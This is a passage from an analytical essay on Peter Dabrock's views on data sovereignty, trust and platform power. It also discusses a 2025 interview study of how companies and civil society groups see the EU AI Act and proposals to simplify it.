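The order matters, because a company that protects its customers only for profit has a reason to stop once the profit disappears.

### The 2018 argument

*Zur Ökonomik und Ethik der Digitalisierung* (HWWI, 2018) is the long version of an article that Dabrock and Henning Vöpel published in *Handelsblatt* on 4 May 2018. That article is very probably the one listed among Dabrock's publications as "Verantwortung statt Tempo". Vöpel was then director of HWWI, an economic research institute in Hamburg. He and Dabrock wrote shortly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car.

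They start from the economics of data. One person's data are almost worthless until a platform combines them with many other people's, so digital services need people to hand data over. But as a platform grows, people have more reason to join it, and it earns more from data they gave away for free. One company tends to win the whole market, and its users come to depend on it.

Vöpel and Dabrock would rather limit the power of such platforms than break them up, because a breakup would also destroy their efficiency. They also want to strengthen users, whose position they compare to that of workers under industrial capitalism. Users could choose between standardised terms and conditions, and data interfaces and data trustees would help them enforce their rights. Platforms would compete on the quality of their algorithms instead of on supposed ownership of data, and would have to explain the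 criteria by which they train their systems.

The authors write that society has so far only weighed competing interests against each other, which won't be enough in the long run. They call privacy and data sovereignty fundamental rights that are also a lasting competitive advantage, mainly because neither companies nor governments can do business successfully for long without trust. They also argue that innovation needs people who deviate from the norm because, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter described it, innovation destroys what came before. China's social scoring punishes deviation, and they conclude that only a free society can stay creative.

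The argument about trust is hard to reconcile with their own account of platforms. If people have more reason to join a larger platform, it can keep customers who distrust it. Markus Horneber, head of the hospital group Agaplesion, made a related point in the Diakonie interview. He said people give internet companies their data and get enormous convenience in return, so a competitor has to offer convenience as well as transparency. Trust becomes an advantage mainly when users can take their data and leave, which interfaces would make easier. The argument therefore supports legislation more strongly than it supports the claim that responsibility will be profitable for companies.

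The argument about creativity is weaker, because a state can punish political dissent and still reward engineers for unusual ideas. Vöpel and Dabrock themselves name Alibaba and Tencent as rivals of Google and Amazon, and they admit that China's social scoring system is a paradise for big data and deep learning.

They give no figures for either claim, and it isn't clear which of them contributed the economic argument, so it is risky to treat the competitive advantage as Dabrock's own finding.

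Three other texts clearly belong to the same debate, but only their titles are known. The title of the 2017 interview calls for a "master plan". The title of Dabrock's (2020) solo column, *Gelebtes Commitment. Vertrauen und Datensouveränität als Kompass europäischer Corporate Digital Responsibility-Ansätze*, describes trust and data sovereignty as the compass for European approaches to corporate digital responsibility, meaning a company's responsibility for how it uses data and digital technology. That fits the 2018 article. The title of his closing speech of February 2021 is the question of whether ethics is a drag on AI or a success factor, and no text giving his answer has turned up.

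### Data sovereignty

Dabrock wants people to be able to steer how their personal data are used, rather than have the data kept closed, which would be the simplest protection. In the Diakonie interview, he welcomed the new possibilities of precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual, and asked how patients could stay in control of their data and influence who receives them. In their 2018 article, he and Vöpel called for a comprehensive law on data to protect people's *informationelle Freiheitsgestaltung*, roughly the freedom to shape one's life with information. The Ethics Council had used the same phrase in the subtitle of its 2017 opinion on big data and health, a collective text from his time as chairman.

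FAU also lists several co-written papers on the idea, including "Sovereignty and Data Sharing" (2018) and "Data Donations As Exercises Of Sovereignty" (2019). The second title shows how the idea differs from secrecy, since people can exercise control over their data by giving them away.

Suppose a kidney patient lets a university hospital train a risk model on her records but refuses to share them with an insurer. Two years later, a company she doesn't trust joins the project. If she signed a broad consent form on admission, she may have little say. With a data trustee, an independent body that manages access on her behalf, she could deny the company access while still letting the researchers use the data they need.

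A patient's control over her data has limits. If she later withdraws altogether, the hospital can delete her records, but the trained model has already learned from them. Her data may also reveal things about other people, and her control over it can't settle a conflict between her and them. Horneber described how sequencing a cancer patient's genome can expose disease risks in siblings, children and parents. Dabrock responded by citing an earlier Ethics Council opinion on genetic diagnosis, which dealt with the right to know, the right not to know and responsibility towards relatives.

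Vöpel and Dabrock recognise part of this problem. They regard digital ethics as a matter for society first, and call it a diversion to demand ever more skills of individuals and expect everyone to code or hack. Asking users to choose between sets of terms and conditions somewhat conflicts with this view. Trustees would take over much of the work of choosing, but the article leaves open who would pay for them and who would check that they act in the user's interest.

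For some uses, individual control gives people little protection. The article mentions software that supposedly detects a person's mood, or a tendency to depression, from facial expressions. An employer could train it on other people's faces, and an applicant's right to refuse would help her little if she lost the job by refusing. Vöpel and Dabrock ask whether the law should ban such technology but don't answer. The AI Act later banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

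### "Five past twelve"

In the Diakonie interview, Dabrock thought society was probably just short of the "point of no return" because the big internet companies had already collected so much data. In 2018 he and Vöpel asked whether it was almost too late or already too late. They thought hardly anyone could stop the digital race, but that people could still help to shape it rather than capitulate.

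In 2025 Dabrock published a short single-author analysis, "Fünf nach zwölf. 'Embracing Hopelessness' im digitalen Neokolonialismus" ("Five past twelve: 'embracing hopelessness' in digital neocolonialism"). Digital neocolonialism usually means that companies from a few powerful countries extract data and profit from the rest of the world and make it dependent on their technology. The text of the analysis has not been found, so its argument can't be assessed. But the title sounds like the pessimistic answer to his question from 2018, and it contrasts with his 2022 essay "Hoffnung trotz Schlamassel!" ("Hope despite the mess!"), whose subtitle rejects resignation.

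In April 2026, after "Fünf nach zwölf", Dabrock and his co-authors at acatech still called for consistent implementation of the EU's digital laws, so the title should not be read as a break with European regulation. His earlier confidence was also limited. In the 2018 article, he doubted that countries share enough values for international rules and warned that the Western model has already lost if its leading players enter a race with digital dictatorships. He may well have become gloomier about who holds power over technology while continuing to support the rules, though a paper with nine authors is imperfect evidence of what any one of them thinks.

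### What companies say about the AI Act

If trust is good for business, companies have a reason to welcome a law that creates it. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) examines how companies and civil society groups see the Act. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association gave the researchers access to its networks. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews, one of them in writing, and then held a workshop with 15 participants. Two researchers grouped recurring statements into themes without starting from a fixed theory.

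A study like this can show how people reason about a law, but it can't establish how common each complaint is or how much compliance costs. Companies also have an interest in lighter duties, and they were discussing high-risk rules that did not yet apply. The study sampled only organisations, so it offers little evidence on whether the Act makes ordinary users more trusting.

Most of the companies supported the Act's aims. SAP, whose ethics panel Dabrock joined in 2018, preferred one European law to 27 national ones and liked the risk-based approach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said the Act provides legal certainty and consumer trust, both of which the market needs to thrive. Dabrock's view is close to this.

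The companies complained mostly about overlap and uncertainty. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with risk-management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu, which makes medical software, considered human oversight the only really new requirement. SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

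Some findings count against the idea that protection encourages AI adoption. Companies reported avoiding high-risk systems, and some of their customers hesitated to use AI because they feared breaking the law later. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment software, described strong hesitation but said Empion wasn't losing deals over it. Clearer guidance might remove much of this fear, so the fear is better evidence against unclear rules than against protection.

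The study also found that customers increasingly favour large, established providers because they assume that these comply with the rules. The forklift maker Jungheinrich praised Adobe and Microsoft for taking their obligations seriously and saw major shortcomings among smaller vendors. This supports Dabrock and Vöpel's argument that regulation can turn trust into a competitive advantage, but it is awkward for Dabrock because some of that advantage goes to the kind of large American company whose power they wanted to limit.

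Careful companies may also be at a disadvantage for now. Zerhusen said that companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on it, while others ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet. If she's right, tougher enforcement would help responsible companies more than lighter rules would.

Civil society groups challenged the premise that regulation stifles innovation. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital-rights organisation, asked what kind of innovation people mean and whom it is for. Another group pointed out that the Act's bans also steer innovation by showing founders which products are unwelcome in Europe.

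### Simpler rules without weaker protection

Hacker and colleagues use "simplification" to mean removing overlaps and closing loopholes while keeping the safeguards. The bank N26, for example, would like regulators to add whatever is missing, such as human oversight, to the existing banking rules, so that it has to document everything only once. Tiplu wants the body that already inspects its medical devices to add the AI Act's requirements to its checklist. Customers and patients lose no protection if one assessment covers everything that two would have. Hacker and colleagues also propose a separate EU instrument on AI in employment, which could add protection where the general law is not specific enough.

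But sometimes the protection itself costs money. One European AI company told the researchers that American companies would fully automate performance management within two years, while Europe kept huge HR departments filling out forms because it wanted a human in the loop. Better drafting wouldn't help this company much, because the savings it wants would require employees to give up human involvement in judgements about their work. In a case like this Europe does have to choose between innovation and protection, and the claim that protection pays is no help if protection turns out to lose money. Dabrock's answer to Diakonie is more useful here because it puts values first, but anyone who adopts it has to accept that protection may sometimes cost more than it earns.

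Companies also wanted more time because the technical standards were late. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, objected that understaffed authorities would be lenient at first anyway, but a formal moratorium would prevent them from pursuing even deliberate and very serious violations. He also found it somewhat hypocritical for businesses to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the discussion.

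Dabrock and his acatech co-authors criticise the digital omnibus for softening Europe's digital laws. Their criticism is fair when applied to the postponement, because job applicants have to wait longer for the high-risk safeguards. It is less fair when applied to the omnibus's wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had told Hacker and colleagues that companies often need sensitive data to test whether a system discriminates, and that small companies couldn't tell how to do so under data-protection law. Clearer permission could make it easier to comply and to find discrimination, although companies will also process more sensitive data as a result.
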